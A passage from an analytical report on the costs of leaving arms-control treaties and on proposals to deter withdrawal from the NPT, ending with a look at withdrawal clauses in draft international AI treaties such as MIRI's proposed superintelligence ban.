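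| United States, INF Treaty, 2019 | Complaints from some allies | Russia could lawfully deploy the missiles in dispute | The end of the treaty |
| United States, Open Skies, 2020 | Its flights over Russia | Its allies lost their flights over Russia too | Russia's own withdrawal |
| Russia, Open Skies, 2021 | Its flights over Europe | None that can be separated from the costs of its war | The invasion of Ukraine |
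| Lithuania, cluster munitions, 2025 | Criticism | None so far | None |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, landmines, 2025–26 | Criticism | Difficulties in operating with allies | Those allies' duties under the treaty |

### North Korea's bill for leaving and its bill for testing

North Korea lost a good deal of aid around the time it left the NPT, but most of the losses had causes other than the withdrawal. Before North Korea announced it was leaving, the US-led consortium had already stopped delivering 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year because of the uranium dispute. American food aid fell from about 207,000 tonnes in 2002 to about 40,000 in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service, then recovered to 110,000 the next year. US officials blamed the reductions partly on North Korea's limits on monitoring.

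North Korea's clearest loss was the two light-water reactors it had been promised. The consortium building them suspended work in December 2003 and cancelled the project in 2006, after spending about $1.5 billion. Leaving the NPT broke a condition of the deal and so contributed to the cancellation, as did the uranium programme and the restart of the frozen facilities. By 2003 North Korea had waited eight years for reactors that were nowhere near completion, so it may not have valued them highly.

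North Korea's neighbours did not punish it by cutting trade. China's trade with North Korea rose from about $740 million in 2002 to $1.7 billion in 2006, according to Chinese customs data. South Korea opened a joint industrial zone just across the border, at Kaesong, in 2004.

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only after the country began testing nuclear weapons, and they did little economic damage at first. They covered arms, luxury goods and nuclear and missile technology, and North Korea's trade with China passed $6 billion in 2013. The Council imposed much tougher sanctions in 2016 and 2017, after three more nuclear tests and a series of long-range missile launches. These banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and capped its oil imports.

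South Korea's trade agency estimates that North Korean exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, a drop of more than 90 percent. The Bank of Korea estimates that the economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018. These are outside estimates because North Korea does not publish reliable statistics, but the fall in exports also appears in Chinese customs records.

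The UN Security Council imposed heavy sanctions on North Korea more than a decade after it left the NPT, citing its nuclear tests and missile launches. Still, North Korea's broken promise may have made the sanctions heavier. India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The Council condemned the tests but did not impose sanctions, and the United States lifted most of its own in 2001. The difference has other possible explanations. North Korea tested far more missiles and openly threatened its neighbours and the United States, while Washington wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan after September 2001.

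The burden of sanctions on North Korea has also depended on its relations with the permanent members of the UN Security Council. In March 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

### Open Skies and the loss of observation flights

The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory at short notice and share the photographs. They had flown more than 1,500 missions since 2002. President Trump announced the US withdrawal on 21 May 2020, and his officials blamed repeated Russian violations. Russia had limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and refused flights close to its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia.

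Several European governments said they shared these complaints but regretted the decision. In July the members held the conference that the treaty requires after a notice of withdrawal, but it did not change the American position. The United States left on 22 November 2020.

By leaving the Open Skies Treaty, the United States lost its observation flights over Russia, which it had made nearly three times as often as Russia had flown over American territory. Because it has excellent satellites, it mainly lost pictures it could share without revealing secrets. Many of its allies had no such satellites and relied more on the flights.

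Russia then asked the remaining members for a written promise not to pass their photographs to the United States, and for a guarantee that it could still fly over American bases in Europe. They did not give the assurances it wanted, and Russia left on 18 December 2021. The European members therefore lost their flights over Russia about two months before it invaded Ukraine. The flights would probably not have changed much, because American intelligence and commercial satellite pictures had already revealed the troop build-up.

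Joe Biden had criticized the withdrawal during the 2020 election campaign, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia that it would not rejoin. Russia was already preparing to leave, which reduced the value of rejoining. The treaty's remaining members can still fly over one another, but it no longer covers the United States or Russia, whose forces were its main focus.

The United States left because of Russian violations and ended up with no remedy for them. Its allies suffered much of the loss, although they had wanted to stay. R, the departing state's exit cost in the earlier payoff model, includes such losses only if that state's government cares about them.

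### The landmine and cluster munitions withdrawals

On 6 March 2025, six months after giving notice, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Lithuania argued that Russia was using the weapons in Ukraine and that it needed every available means of defence. Many members expressed regret, and human rights groups warned that more withdrawals would follow.

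Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa landmine convention. Finland announced the same plan in April. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025 and Finland on 10 January 2026. Poland was the last of the five to leave, on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and the convention now has 162 members.

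All five governments cited the worsening security situation near Russia, which has never joined the convention. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* attributes Finland's decision mainly to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the fighting in Ukraine, but also mentions political changes in Finland and the United States. None of the five accused another member of cheating. They left because of a threat from outside the treaty, the kind the drafters of the 1963 clause had in mind when they worried about China.

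All five countries border Russia, and that shared threat explains the timing of their withdrawals better than the idea that Lithuania's first withdrawal showed the others that leaving was safe. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one departure from an organization does not usually prompt more unless the first state is powerful, which Lithuania is not. They also find that clusters of withdrawals tend to appear in periods of geopolitical turmoil. Sometimes several states leave because they have the same complaint. Still, Lithuania lost little by its first withdrawal, which may have made the later ones a little easier to defend.

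The reaction was mostly verbal. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the convention and said it regretted Finland's decision. Campaigners were harsher. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026) refers in its title to decades of humanitarian progress. No member imposed sanctions on any of the five, and NATO allies did not reduce their commitment to defend them.

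The most concrete consequence of leaving is that military cooperation with allies becomes harder. The convention forbids its members to help anyone else use mines, and most NATO members still belong to it. FOI expects particular difficulties between Finland and Sweden, which have close defence ties, because Sweden interprets the convention strictly. A Swedish unit under joint command might have to refuse to help plan or build a defensive line that included Finnish mines. Allies can probably find ways around this, but they will have to agree on them before a war starts.

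Finland also has to pay to replace the mines it gave up. It joined the convention in 2012 and destroyed more than a million of them. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland now plans to buy one million new mines and has set aside about €100 million for them. It expects to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and to have Finnish factories producing the mines by 2028. This cost comes from Finland's decision to rearm, and other governments did not impose it. The remaining members have about two years to respond between Finland's withdrawal and its first new mines, but they do not want to punish it.

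Civilians may suffer more from withdrawal than any government does. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The European withdrawals cannot have caused these casualties, because the Baltic states left only in the last week of that year and the other two states left in 2026. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. Any casualties from new European mines would probably come during or after a war with Russia.

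### Who can leave cheaply

Power seems to protect a state from punishment. The United States left three security treaties between 2002 and 2020, and no government imposed sanctions on it for doing so. It can veto Security Council action, and few countries could afford to cut their trade with it. This is compatible with Schmidt's finding that major powers lose more cooperation than smaller states, because governments can decline to join new agreements with a great power far more easily than they can punish it.

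A state can also leave with few consequences if powerful allies sympathize with its reasons. Estonia has only about 1.4 million people, but its NATO allies shared its fear of Russia, and many had been sending weapons to Ukraine. North Korea had no such sympathy in 2003, but China kept the Security Council from acting.

Schmidt expects states that leave treaties to find it harder to bring others together on new ones. Finland has not had that problem so far. On 28 October 2026, nine days after news of its plan to buy mines, President Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hosted a virtual meeting of leaders from 29 countries on keeping advanced AI under human control. Norway co-hosted even though it had criticized Finland's withdrawal. But attending a meeting is much easier than ratifying a treaty, so Schmidt's prediction will only really be tested if Finland asks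 other countries for binding promises. Zaghloul sees a tension between Finland's two policies, since it left one agreement because a rival never joined and now wants limits on a technology that other countries lead.

The consequences of leaving a treaty depend heavily on what the state does afterward. North Korea's trade grew in the three years between its withdrawal and its first nuclear test, and collapsed after the tests of 2016 and 2017. Finland says it will keep its mines in storage in peacetime. Its allies would probably be less forgiving if it exported them or laid them where civilians live.

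Leaving a treaty probably harms a state more than these cases suggest, because governments that expect serious harm tend to stay. If fear of more sanctions or another attack has kept Iran in the NPT, a study of states that left would not include that deterrent effect.

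## Proposals since 2003 to attach consequences to leaving the NPT

The NPT attaches no consequences to withdrawal, so the sanctions or attacks that Iran risks by leaving would come from other governments. After North Korea left, France, Germany, the European Union and the United States proposed consequences at the treaty's meetings between 2004 and 2010, and outside experts offered their own plans. The proposals were to hold a departing state responsible for earlier violations, keep its facilities under safeguards, take back what it had imported, commit the Security Council in advance to respond, or at least bring the members together quickly.

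Ford describes the global response as "all but nonexistent". The Security Council adopted a resolution in 2009 that dealt with withdrawal, but most of its text on the subject is advice to countries that export nuclear goods.

### Responsibility for earlier violations

Germany made the simplest proposal in a working paper of April 2004, which asked members to affirm that a state that leaves the NPT is "still accountable for breaches" it committed as a member. France took the same position a few days later. The United States followed at the 2005 review conference, where Sally Horn, a State Department official, argued in *NPT Article X* (Horn 2005) that a state that violates the treaty and then leaves should not benefit "in any way from its deceit".

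The German wording would have added little to the law, since Article 70 of the Vienna Convention already preserves responsibility for past violations. North Korea's false declaration of 1992 and its refusal of the special inspection remained violations after it left the NPT. If the members had adopted the wording before 2003, it would have helped governments answer the argument that North Korea was merely using a treaty right. But it would not have got inspectors into Yongbyon, because only the Security Council had the power to act on the violations, and China was opposed.

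Germany also proposed a much stronger rule, under which a state could not use its right to withdraw while it "is or is alleged to be" in non-compliance. Bunn and Rhinelander endorsed this for states actually in non-compliance. Either version would have barred North Korea from leaving in 2003, because the IAEA's board had found it in non-compliance ten years earlier. But North Korea had expelled the inspectors while still a member, so keeping it in the treaty would not have brought them back.

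The words "alleged to be" are also a problem because any government could block a rival's withdrawal by accusing it of cheating. Limiting the rule to proven violators would require someone to decide which states have violated the treaty. Ford points out that the IAEA has no power to find that a state has violated the NPT. Its board can find a breach of a safeguards agreement, but each government has to judge for itself whether a state has broken the treaty.

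A panel of former presidents and ministers, appointed by the UN secretary-general, recommended that whenever a state gives notice of withdrawal, its compliance with the treaty should be verified immediately, on the Security Council's orders if necessary. When North Korea gave notice in January 2003, this would have required the Council to send back inspectors whom the country had expelled about ten days before.

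In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) mention a voluntary alternative in which as many members as possible would renounce their right to leave, at least until the next review conference. The states most likely to leave would presumably not volunteer.

### Safeguards that outlast membership

The standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as a state belongs to the NPT. A departing state can therefore lawfully end inspections at the facilities it built as a member. Several proposals would have required those facilities to stay under safeguards after withdrawal, but they differed in what they covered.

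Germany wanted to restrict equipment, technology and know-how that a state had obtained because of its NPT membership. In 2005 Luxembourg, on behalf of the European Union, proposed restricting all of a departing state's existing nuclear material, equipment, technology and facilities to peaceful uses under IAEA safeguards. A group of experts from Stanford and Princeton universities also wanted everything a state possessed when it withdrew to stay under safeguards. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, proposed in 2020 that "irreversible" safeguards should cover all sensitive fuel-cycle facilities, mainly enrichment and reprocessing plants. He also proposed banning the use of previously safeguarded material and facilities for weapons.

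The differences in scope matter a great deal in North Korea's case. Its plutonium came from the small reactor at Yongbyon, which it had largely built before joining the NPT in December 1985. Bunn and Rhinelander report that North Korea copied a publicly available British design and probably fuelled the reactor mostly with uranium from its own mines.

| Proposal | What it would restrict after withdrawal | Would it have covered the Yongbyon reactor? |
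|---|---|---|
| France, 2004 | Nuclear goods and technology acquired from others during membership | Probably not |
| Germany, 2004 | Equipment, technology and know-how obtained because of membership | Doubtful |
| European Union, 2005 | All existing nuclear material, technology and facilities | Yes |
| Stanford and Princeton group, by 2005 | All nuclear material, facilities and related equipment held at exit | Yes |
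| Goldschmidt, 2020 | Sensitive fuel-cycle facilities, plus anything previously under safeguards | Yes |

Ford proposes that each NPT member negotiate a second safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which would take effect only if the state withdrew from the treaty. It would be based on the older type of agreement, which does not depend on NPT membership, so safeguards would continue after withdrawal.

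If North Korea had signed such an agreement in 1992 and listed the reactor and the reprocessing plant in it, the IAEA would have kept a clear right to inspect both after April 2003. North Korea would very likely have kept the inspectors out anyway, as it had in December 2002. But each refusal would have been a new violation of an agreement in force, which the IAEA could have kept reporting to the Security Council, and North Korea could not have replied that it had lawfully left the NPT.

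The main difficulty is getting states to sign. Ford's plan would require a new agreement with every member that has no nuclear weapons, and a government that wants to keep its options open has a strong reason to refuse. Agreements of the older type also apply only to particular facilities and materials, so they would not have covered North Korea's suspected uranium enrichment, which it had never declared.

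### Returning what suppliers provided

France wanted a departing state to give back the nuclear materials, facilities and technology it had acquired from other countries. Those countries had sold them on the understanding that the buyer would stay in the NPT and accept safeguards, so the buyer should not keep them after it left. Bunn and Rhinelander add that suppliers have their own reason to want the goods back, because a supplier whose reactor ended up in a weapons programme might itself seem to have broken the NPT, which forbids providing nuclear goods to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply.

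The American proposal was more detailed. Horn said that suppliers should stop all nuclear trade with a country that had left and was pursuing nuclear weapons or activities outside safeguards. They should also reserve the right, in their supply agreements, to demand that the country stop using items already delivered and either return or eliminate them. If necessary, the Security Council could order this. Horn noted that the IAEA's statute already lets the agency take back goods provided for agency projects if the recipient breaks its safeguards agreement and does not correct the violation.

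In 2008, South Korea joined the United States in a similar paper calling on all countries to end nuclear cooperation with any state that left the NPT.

A right to demand the return of supplied nuclear equipment would have achieved almost nothing in North Korea's case. The Soviet Union had supplied a research reactor and trained North Korean scientists, beginning in the 1950s, long before the country joined the treaty. Russia could perhaps have asked for the reactor back, but not for the training or the home-built reactor that produced the plutonium. The US-led consortium had not finished the two large reactors it had promised.

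A right of return also works only if the supplier uses it. The supplier may be an ally of the departing state or want to protect a profitable contract. It may also not want the goods back, because a power reactor that has been running for years is radioactive and too large to ship. Shutting the reactor down or cutting off its fuel is more realistic.

The threat of a fuel cutoff would be more serious for a country that relies on imports. Some South Korean politicians have called for nuclear weapons, but the country gets about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and buys its enriched uranium abroad. A halt in deliveries would eventually close its reactors. The threat therefore puts more pressure on countries that trade openly than on those that have prepared to do without suppliers.

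### Committing the Security Council in advance

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, thought notice of withdrawal from the NPT "should prompt an automatic review" by the Security Council. Horn wanted the Council to meet promptly, examine the departing state's reasons and look for ways to resolve its complaints without a withdrawal. The Council could also ask the IAEA for the state's safeguards record and details of its stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium.

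If the Security Council had met promptly, it would have first discussed North Korea's withdrawal in January 2003 instead of April. China would have raised the same objections, but the Council might at least have had to say whether one day's notice was enough.

Bunn and Rhinelander wanted the Security Council to settle its policy before the next withdrawal. They proposed a resolution or statement that the Council would examine every withdrawal notice to see whether the state was leaving to make nuclear weapons. Their model was Resolution 1540 of 2004, which imposed general rules on all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The 2005 NPT conference could have asked the Council for a similar resolution on withdrawal.

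Goldschmidt's 2020 plan was the most ambitious. The Security Council would adopt a binding resolution that applied to all NPT members rather than to a named state. The resolution would give the IAEA stronger inspection rights in any state it had found in non-compliance, and would make the surviving safeguards described above compulsory. It would also declare in advance that any notice of withdrawal was a threat to international peace, a finding the Council must make before it can impose sanctions. In a narrower version, a notice would count as a threat only if the IAEA had already found that the state had violated its safeguards obligations.

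The narrower version would not have covered North Korea's first attempt to leave, because North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 and the IAEA's board did not find it in non-compliance until 1 April. A state under investigation would have an incentive to give notice before the board could vote. Either version would have covered North Korea's second attempt, in 2003, because the finding was by then ten years old.

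If Goldschmidt's resolution had been in place, the Security Council would have treated North Korea's withdrawal announcement of 10 January 2003 as a threat to peace from the start. After the withdrawal took effect in April, North Korea could not lawfully have used the plutonium in its 8,000 stored fuel rods for weapons, and its reprocessing plant would have had to stay under safeguards. North Korea would probably have ignored both duties, but it would then have been violating a binding Council resolution from the spring of 2003, more than three years before Resolution 1718. Sanctions would still have required another resolution, which China could have vetoed.

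A standing resolution could avoid that second vote by making the sanctions automatic. The Council did something similar with Iran in Resolution 2231 of 2015. Any party to the nuclear deal could report a serious violation, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a vote any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process in August 2025, and Russia and China could not stop it. They then said the sanctions had no legal force, so an automatic penalty still depends on governments to carry it out.

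A permanent member can also veto the standing resolution itself. Ford blames Russia and China for the lack of one, arguing that they tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. This is a former American official's view of two rivals, and it doesn't fit all of the record, since both countries voted for the sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The record suggests that they prefer to decide case by case, as China did in 1993 and 2003.

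The United States may want the same freedom. Ford concedes that an ally such as Japan, Poland or South Korea might one day have a good reason to leave, if it faced invasion and could no longer rely on American protection. A resolution that treated every withdrawal as a threat to peace would apply to such an ally too.

### An emergency meeting of the members

In 2005, Canada suggested that the NPT's members meet every year and that a small standing committee be able to call an emergency session if a state gave notice of withdrawal. The NPT has no organization of its own. Bunn and Rhinelander write that when the Security Council failed to act in 2003, the treaty's members had no "mechanism or authority to act" themselves.

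North Korea announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, but the treaty's members did not meet until the end of April, when the three-month notice period had, on the usual view, already expired. Under Canada's proposal, they could have met in January or February, while North Korea was still a member. They could have rejected its argument that it needed to give only one day's notice, questioned its reasons for leaving and agreed on how to treat it afterwards, in which case the chairman in Geneva might not have needed to hide its nameplate.

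Such a meeting would have had no power over North Korea. NPT conferences also decide by consensus, so any member could have blocked a statement, perhaps even the departing one. Results under other treaties have been mixed. The conference that followed the US notice of withdrawal from Open Skies did not change the American position. The Ottawa convention's members did tell Ukraine that it could not suspend the treaty, but Ukraine did not change course either.

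This was nevertheless the least demanding of the proposals, since it would have imposed no new duties on anyone. Horn made an even more modest suggestion, that the three depositaries should consult when a state gave notice. The three could not agree on whether North Korea had left.

### What Resolution 1887 says

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1887 unanimously on 24 September 2009, at a meeting of national leaders chaired by President Barack Obama. Three of its paragraphs deal with leaving the NPT or ending safeguards.

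In the first, the Council "undertakes to address without delay" any notice of withdrawal, including the events the departing state cites as its reasons. It also affirms that the state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.

The second paragraph "encourages" exporting countries to include a right of return in their nuclear sales. The supplier could demand its material and equipment back if the buyer ended or withdrew from its safeguards agreement, or if the IAEA's board found the buyer in non-compliance with it. The right would also cover plutonium or enriched uranium that the buyer had produced with those goods.

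The third "urges" exporters to require that safeguards continue on the same goods, and on nuclear material produced with them, if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement.

The UN Charter requires countries to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but "encourages" and "urges" are recommendations, so no exporter broke the law by ignoring them. The sentence about responsibility for past violations restates existing law.

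The only real promise is the Council's undertaking to consider a withdrawal notice without delay, which Ford leaves out when he describes the resolution as non-binding. The promise is small, since it sets no deadline and does not specify what the Council must do after the discussion. Putting a subject on the Council's agenda is also a procedural matter, which needs nine votes and cannot be vetoed. The Council therefore committed itself to a step that China could not have blocked in 2003, and left the veto in place for anything that might follow. No state has given notice under the NPT since 2009, so the undertaking remains untested.

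### What suppliers adopted

Nuclear exporters coordinate mainly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common guidelines for nuclear sales. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export laws. In 2005 the group agreed that suppliers and buyers should work out *fallback safeguards*, arrangements that would take over if the IAEA could no longer inspect. In 2011 it tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology. Among other conditions, a buyer of this technology must now have an agreement with the supplier that provides for safeguards "in perpetuity".

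The 2011 rule covers the most dangerous exports, but countries rarely sell them. It also doesn't cover plants that a state builds itself or equips through the black market.

Since 1978, American law has normally required return rights in nuclear cooperation agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons. These rights let the United States demand its exports back if the other country tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. More than a decade after Resolution 1887, Ford was still urging other suppliers to insist on such clauses. He would treat a buyer's refusal as a sign that it might want nuclear weapons.

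Ford does not expect the Security Council to agree on general rules, so he wants like-minded governments to act without it. They would pass laws that impose sanctions when a violator leaves the NPT, and would agree within their alliances that such a withdrawal threatens them all. This avoids the veto, but it would have put limited pressure on North Korea in 2003 because the country traded little with the United States and its trade with China was growing. The approach should work better against a country that depends on Western markets.

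### The objections of non-aligned states

Much of the resistance came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. Many of its members regard withdrawal as a sovereign right that other states should not impede, though they do not necessarily want anyone to leave the NPT. Brazil had made a similar argument in 1968, complaining that a requirement to report to the Security Council would limit the right to leave. The Soviet delegate answered that the treaty's effectiveness was "bound to be related to the powers of the Security Council", and the requirement stayed in the treaty.

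Horn agreed that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right", but said other members had an equal right to consider what a withdrawal meant for their own security. Goldschmidt also accepted that nobody could deny members the right to leave, and wanted only to discourage them from using it. Many supporters limited their proposals to states that had violated the treaty. According to Ford, this did little to win over the non-aligned states.

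Another objection is that new conditions on withdrawal would amend the treaty without following its amendment procedure. An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of members, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Even Ford sees something "anomalous" in changing the terms after a country has signed a treaty with an explicit right to leave.

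This objection is stronger against some proposals than others. Germany's proposed ban on withdrawal by alleged violators would have changed Article X, which contains no such exception. A return clause in a sales contract doesn't change the treaty, because the buyer accepts the clause as part of the purchase. The Security Council's power to respond to threats to peace comes from the UN Charter, not the NPT. Safeguards that continue after withdrawal are an intermediate case. They are unobjectionable if a state agrees to them separately, but much harder to justify if the Council imposes them on a state that has broken no rule.

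The non-aligned states' most fundamental objection is that the proposals are unfair. Some non-aligned governments see the members' 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely as part of a bargain in which the five nuclear-weapon states would disarm. They do not want to make leaving harder while, in their view, the five are not keeping their side of the bargain.

Ford replies that this misreads the treaty's history, and that the NPT benefits countries without nuclear weapons by restraining their neighbours and rivals. That is a good reason for them to stay in the treaty, but a weaker reason to accept stricter exit terms while the nuclear-weapon states offer nothing new in return.

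Some governments may object for a more practical reason. Ford suggests that Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey all have an interest in keeping withdrawal easy because they might want to withdraw themselves. It is hard to tell from a diplomatic speech whether a country objects on principle or wants to keep the option of leaving.

Ford favours deterring nearly all withdrawals, but he also raises an objection of principle. A democracy facing conquest might truthfully say that its supreme interests were in danger, and he thinks it would be wrong to deny it the right to leave. He cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which he interprets to mean that a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The court said it could not reach a definite conclusion on that question, so the opinion supports Ford less than he suggests, though his moral argument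 does not depend on it.

### From the 2005 conference to 2026

The treaty's review conferences were the obvious place to adopt these proposals, but they rarely reach substantive agreement. The 2005 conference, the first after North Korea left the treaty, ended without one.

The 2010 conference did agree on a plan of 64 actions, but none of them set consequences for withdrawal. Withdrawal was discussed only in a separate review of the treaty, which the conference's president issued on his own responsibility. The review reaffirmed the right to leave and recorded that members disagreed about how other international law affected that right. It also noted many states' view that a departing member remains responsible for earlier violations, and mentioned that suppliers could consider contract clauses requiring the return or dismantling of what they had supplied.

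No review conference since then has agreed on a substantive outcome, though none failed because of withdrawal. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked the 2015 outcome over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which it occupied.

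The issue stayed on the agenda. In May 2024 eleven countries, known as the Vienna Group of Ten, submitted *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper on several technical subjects. The last item in its title is "discouraging withdrawal". The United Nations (2026) also listed measures to address withdrawal among the topics for the 2026 conference, which opened in New York on 27 April.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, included two paragraphs on Article X in the first draft of the outcome document and left their substance unchanged in the first revision. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, counts 93 operative paragraphs in the second revision and 45 in the third. The last version, Rev.4, no longer had a separate section on withdrawal. Its five themes were disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses of nuclear energy and the review process, according to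 the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The disputes on the final day concerned other subjects. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes a midnight draft that dropped paragraphs on nuclear sharing and the Korean peninsula. Earlier versions had called on North Korea to return to the treaty. The Korean paragraph was apparently dropped because Russia objected, to the dismay of Japan and South Korea.

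That call fits awkwardly with the members' other statements about North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* says the other members do not recognize its exit as legally valid, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026) still counts it among the treaty's 191 parties. If North Korea never validly left, it does not need to return. Twenty-three years after the exit, the members could not agree on a paragraph about North Korea, the only country that has tried to leave.

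The most difficult paragraph of the conference document said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on criticism of Iran, while Iran objected to being named and to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. Read literally, "never" extended the treaty's ban, which applies to a state only while it is a member, to Iran even after withdrawal. The document could not have made this extension legally binding.

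On 22 May Viet decided not to put the draft forward for adoption, so the conference adopted nothing on withdrawal. Sethi and Samudra (2026) argue that no single state is to blame, because the divisions come from structural problems in the treaty that have been worsening for decades.

The conference also gave the non-aligned states new evidence for their complaint about fairness. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned them afterwards that it was wrong to assume other countries would keep their promises regardless.

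NPT members are next scheduled to meet in 2028, to prepare for a review conference in 2031. If Iran gave notice of withdrawal in early 2027, the three-month notice period would end more than a year before that meeting.

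## Withdrawal terms in draft AI treaties

The NPT's members began negotiating the consequences of withdrawal only after North Korea had left. Governments drafting a treaty on AI could settle those consequences before any country joins. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. But the United States and China have started talking about its risks, and researchers have drafted possible withdrawal terms.

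### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Officials met shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

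The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but it produced plans for a regular dialogue and a channel to help defuse serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI. Both statements describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and neither mentions limits.

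Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and does not restrict what anyone may build.

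### An easy exit from a human rights treaty

One international AI treaty already has exit terms. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. A party to the convention may leave at any time without giving a reason. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so notice received on 10 January takes effect on 1 May.

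Such an easy exit does little harm because the convention restricts little that would give a government reason to leave. The Council of Europe's text excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and members do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government could therefore pursue a dangerous military AI system without leaving, whereas under a treaty that limited frontier AI it would have to leave or cheat.

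### Article XV of the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has published a complete draft of an AI treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until researchers knew how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

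The draft would ban using more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) to train any model. Members would also have to move every covered chip cluster into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* puts the threshold for a covered cluster at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and a technical body would do the monitoring.

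Article XV, on withdrawal, starts with the supreme-interests clause of 1963, almost word for word. It then adds four things:

- The departing state must give 12 months' notice.
- During that year it must help the other members certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves.
- It must hand over its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a custodian approved by the council, or disable them permanently.
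- After it leaves, the others may still take "Protective Actions" against it, up to military strikes, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues admit that the measures required during the notice period "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record of withdrawal provisions". The 12-month length of that period has a precedent in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. As a precedent for acting against a state after it withdraws, they cite Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. That precedent is fairly weak because the Council acted under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea, whereas Article XV would let individual states use force against a former member.

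Article XV's duty to give up chips is much stronger than the proposals made for the NPT after North Korea withdrew. It covers chips from any source, including those a state made itself, which would be the equivalent of North Korea's home-built Yongbyon reactor. It also takes effect before the state leaves, so it depends less on inspectors having access afterwards.

### Gaps in the wording

The history of the NPT shows some weaknesses in Article XV. A departing state has to notify only the technical body and does not have to give reasons. The draft says the state "shall give notice" 12 months in advance, but not that the withdrawal takes effect only after those 12 months. If Asada's reading of the NPT is applied to the draft, a state that gave one day's notice might still leave validly. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty has a sentence that prevents this, and the drafters could copy it.

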